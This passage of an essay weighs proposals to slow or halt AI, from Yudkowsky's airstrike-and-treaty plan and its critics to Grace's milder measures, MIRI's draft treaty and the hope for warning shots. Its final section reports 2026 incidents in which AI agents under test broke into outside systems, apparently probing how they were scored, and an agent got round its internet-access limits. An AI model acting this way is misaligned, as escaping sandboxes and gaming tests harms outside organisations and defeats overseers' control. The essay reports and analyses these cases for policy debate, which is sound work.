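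One defender on LessWrong compared the threat to society's willingness to shoot bank robbers, which is meant to deter robbery. Accepting a risk also differs from wanting the event. Someone who drives to work accepts a small chance of a fatal crash but doesn't prefer a crash to staying at home.

This is a good answer to the claim that Yudkowsky wanted a nuclear war, but other things he wrote make it less complete. He said that threatening force without having to use it is not very different, morally, from using it. On Twitter, someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). He replied that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, and that humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later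 deleted the tweet because he worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

A LessWrong commenter saw no evidence that Yudkowsky supported a first strike, but still thought the tweet showed that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. That seems a fair reading, and VICE's headline is accurate to that extent. The preference is less strange than it sounds, because if AGI were certain to kill everyone, those who died in the war would have died anyway and the survivors would be better off. Someone could therefore prefer the war without giving any weight to the distant future. The commenter accepted this reasoning but objected to the certainty, since well-informed people disagree widely about how hard it is to make AI safe.

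The level of risk matters just as much for the airstrikes. Suppose a rogue data centre has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and bombing it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills four billion people. Leaving the data centre alone would kill four billion people on average, while bombing it would kill 200 million if the strike removed the danger completely. The strike would save lives on average as long as the data centre's risk was above 2.5%.

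A LessWrong reader who put the risk from AI at around 1% made much the same point, writing that most people would agree the proposals were deranged if the risk were 1% and would support them if it were 50% or more. Someone else replied that a 1% risk to eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million deaths, which would still justify several decades of safety research.

These calculations count only people alive today. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives also count, and civilisation is certain to recover from the war, the break-even risk falls from 2.5% to two millionths of a percent. A government that reasoned this way would bomb a data centre on almost any suspicion. Yudkowsky's policy would therefore be much more dangerous under the single-priority view than if governments acted only on strong evidence of a large risk.

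### Objections from Yudkowsky's own side

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum granted that the plan might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thought doom nearly certain, but argued against it for everyone else. The critic imagined China giving the United States six months to close OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres if it refused. The critic gave the United States less than a 1% chance of complying, because giving in would invite more ultimatums. The critic thought it more likely to hide its data centres and speed up AI research, hoping to find a defence against nuclear weapons. When the six months ended, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI would be at least as dangerous as before.

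Yudkowsky's plan involves a group of countries bound by a treaty, which would give the threat more authority. But the critic thought the group would be in the same position as China in the example if a nuclear power refused to join. This objection fits Tomasik's expectation that fear of war makes governments develop AI faster and less carefully.

The critic also thought that a world worried enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as spending trillions on safety research, imposing sanctions or cutting off a country's supply of chips. And if a hostile AI already existed, it could exploit a government's willingness to act on slight suspicion by spreading false evidence that a nuclear power had hidden GPU clusters, much as claims about nonexistent weapons preceded the invasion of Iraq.

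Some of the objections were moral. If Uganda, which had signed nothing, tried to build an AI to cure a local disease, the plan would let other countries order Uganda to stop and bomb it if it refused. The critic thought this would be wrong even if they compensated Uganda in other ways.

A reader replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how countries would enforce a treaty, and that treaties in general rely on force. Another disagreed, saying that countries usually keep treaties because they fear sanctions or because other countries would stop complying too.

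Others doubted that a long halt would achieve much. One LessWrong reader argued that engineers learn from failures, so a world that could not build large AI systems would learn almost nothing in 30 years about controlling them. If advanced AI would otherwise have ended ageing, the halt would also lead to at least 1.9 billion deaths. Another reader answered that safety depends on government as well as engineering, and that countries need years to develop good regulation and spread it around the world.

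The dispute was also about how people should discuss such things. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, a LessWrong post on AI policy, distinguishes between decoupling norms, under which people judge whether a claim is true separately from its implications, and contextualizing norms, under which the implications matter too. Policy debates follow contextualizing norms, so listeners often take a claim that one outcome is worse than another as support for a course of action. Many of Yudkowsky's readers on LessWrong were used to decoupling, but most readers of Time were not. Even the defender who compared the threat to shooting bank robbers would have left out the two sentences that critics quoted most.

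### Slowing AI without a disaster

Three months before the Time article, Grace (2022) made a milder case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She found it odd that people who feared extinction would spend years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, but would dismiss any attempt to stop people from building a dangerous one as unrealistic. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI down, but thought the obvious first guess was "probably".

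She listed ordinary ways of "slowing down AI", a phrase she suspected made people think of terrorism or an impossibly perfect world agreement. Researchers could refuse to work on dangerous systems and persuade colleagues to do the same. Funders could move money from making models larger to understanding them, companies could agree in advance on what would make them pause, and governments could regulate the chip trade. Journals could delay publishing dangerous results, as Leo Szilard and other physicists had arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

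Grace listed valuable technologies that people had resisted for a long time out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food. These cases contradict the common assumption that such resistance cannot last. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Sometimes even a small obstacle was enough to delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

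These examples show that people often slow down useful technologies, sometimes with terrible consequences. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of the technologies on Grace's list offered both such large profits and such large military advantages. She answered the objection that careful countries and companies would slow down while reckless ones went ahead. She said coordination doesn't always need a treaty covering everyone, since shared beliefs and social disapproval also stop people from doing things.

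Her measures have a clear advantage over a catastrophe because people can aim them at capability work, whereas a war could also kill safety researchers. A funder who moves 100 people from capability work to safety work slows the first and speeds up the second. Nobody has to die, and the funder can reverse the decision if it turns out to be a mistake.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI now campaigns for a version of what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says that since changing its strategy in 2024, it has worked to inform policymakers and the public about the risks of advanced AI and the need for a global halt. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its conclusion. That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would start with the United States and China and that other countries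 could join later.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban training runs that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and inspectors would monitor any above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training GPT-4 took more than 10<sup>25</sup>, so the ban would cover models trained with a tenth as much computation. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that could make powerful AI cheaper to build.

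Countries could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after trying everything else, they could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the site. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, minimize other harm and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. A council of the treaty's leading members would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that countries that understand the danger may attack each other's AI projects anyway, and that inspections would give them a safer alternative.

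Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about nuclear risk. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from 2026, he considered what should happen if North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He would warn North Korea that other countries would destroy the site with conventional weapons. He did not expect it to respond with nuclear weapons, and he did not think fear of that response should stop the strike. He called the taboo against using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs since the Second World War. He also pointed out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to every country.

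*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that its proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concedes that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI has collected statements from the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that China is willing to cooperate on AI. In its summary of the treaty, MIRI says that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, and suggests that public pressure, a better understanding among policymakers, or "an alarming crisis or near miss" might prompt rapid action.

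### The hope for a warning shot

A crisis of this kind is often called a warning shot, meaning a limited accident that leads people to take a larger danger seriously. It works only through what people learn from it, so it may do very little damage, whereas a war or a slump could slow AI even if nobody learned anything.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an argument for welcoming small and medium-sized catastrophes because they act like an inoculation, in which the shock of surviving a weaker form of a danger prepares people for the form that could destroy humanity. He called this attitude callous and did not endorse it. He used it to introduce "second-guessing arguments", which assume that people will respond better to someone playing on their biases than to an honest explanation of the danger. By similar reasoning, a person who feared a technology might want research on it to start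 immediately, because the public will not prepare until it sees the technology coming.

Anyone who relies on such an argument has to predict how frightened people will behave, which is often harder than predicting how people will respond to accurate information. And if people who warn about AI appear to hope for accidents, companies and governments have good reason to distrust them.

The 2013 debate about economic growth included a milder example. One LessWrong commenter thought a slowdown would make people more willing to take technological risks to restore growth, and less willing to listen to anyone who worried about AI. Another thought slow growth might just as easily make people pessimistic about technology, and that a booming society would want to go ahead with everything at full speed. A further comment suggested that this recklessness could help. Such a society might sell a robot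 that turned out to be obviously unfriendly but could not improve itself. An expensive recall, angry customers and wide press coverage would then teach people to take AI safety seriously.

Nobody dies in this example, and it favours fast economic growth, the opposite of what Yudkowsky had suggested. Someone who thinks only about the order in which technologies arrive can therefore favour either fast or slow growth, depending on whether they expect safety to come from early mistakes or from extra time.

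In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, used the COVID-19 pandemic to question whether institutions learn from such warnings. She considered a scenario in which advanced AI arrives gradually, with the world economy doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one. In theory, this gives people the chance to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that they have a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic gave people the same chances and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

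Governments had already dealt with SARS, a related disease, but the lessons did not transfer well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. As late as March 2020, some people were saying the virus was no worse than flu. Krakovna expected advanced AI to be an even harder case, because its danger is less tangible and less well understood.

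One commenter thought AI would give institutions more time than COVID-19 had. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a pandemic but might be fast enough if AI advances over several years. Developers can also keep a dangerous AI system from being used, while health officials can only limit the damage from a new disease. Another commenter replied that many of the failures in 2020 involved familiar problems, such as regulators who obstructed testing, so more time might not have prevented them.

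A later comment on the post gave evidence for both sides. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory had not led to any significant new effort to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. But governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggests institutions can improve when they get the same kind of warning again.

### What the accidents of 2026 changed

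In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

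These accidents come close to an ideal warning shot because they happened at two leading developers, affected real organisations outside the laboratory, and led to detailed public reports within weeks. They also weaken VICE's argument that dangerous AI was far off, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Less than a week later, AFP reported that OpenAI had started to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

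The attack on Hugging Face almost certainly contributed to OpenAI's pause, but the company might have stopped some of this work even if its agents had never attacked anyone. On 7 August Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and that it had paused internal work that did not meet its new controls.

In the 2013 race model, a two-week delay closes about 0.4% of the ten-year gap between dangerous AI and safety, if safety work continues as usual. But outside tests of hacking ability are also safety work, and Anthropic stopped them. Because the accidents happened during tests, the response slowed some of the research needed to understand the danger.

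OpenAI had another accident on 20 September when, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

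This sequence supports both lessons from COVID-19. After the July attack, OpenAI still failed to prevent another escape ten weeks later, but it responded to that accident with a much broader pause. The pause again included evaluation, so it probably held back some safety work too.

Other companies continued their AI work. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September. A pause at one company delays dangerous AI only if that company would have built it first, and then only until a rival catches up. Still, the accidents slowed two developers for at least a few weeks without killing large numbers of people, while AI research as a whole kept growing through a pandemic that killed millions.

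Public calls for restraint also increased. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. MIRI wrote that over a thousand employees had joined AI chief executives in calling for a possible slowdown.

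The accidents can't explain all of this. Amodei also wrote that AI had begun to improve AI across the industry, which would worry him even if no agent had escaped. MIRI linked the public debate to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

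The American government's response was mixed. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which is the clearest political effect of that accident. But in mid-September President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, and at the end of the month he promised never to "stifle" it. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it is much weaker than the law Yudkowsky wanted.

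The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Secure communication between US and Chinese officials is an early step in MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty, but the plan then requires both governments to accept limits on AI training that each can verify.
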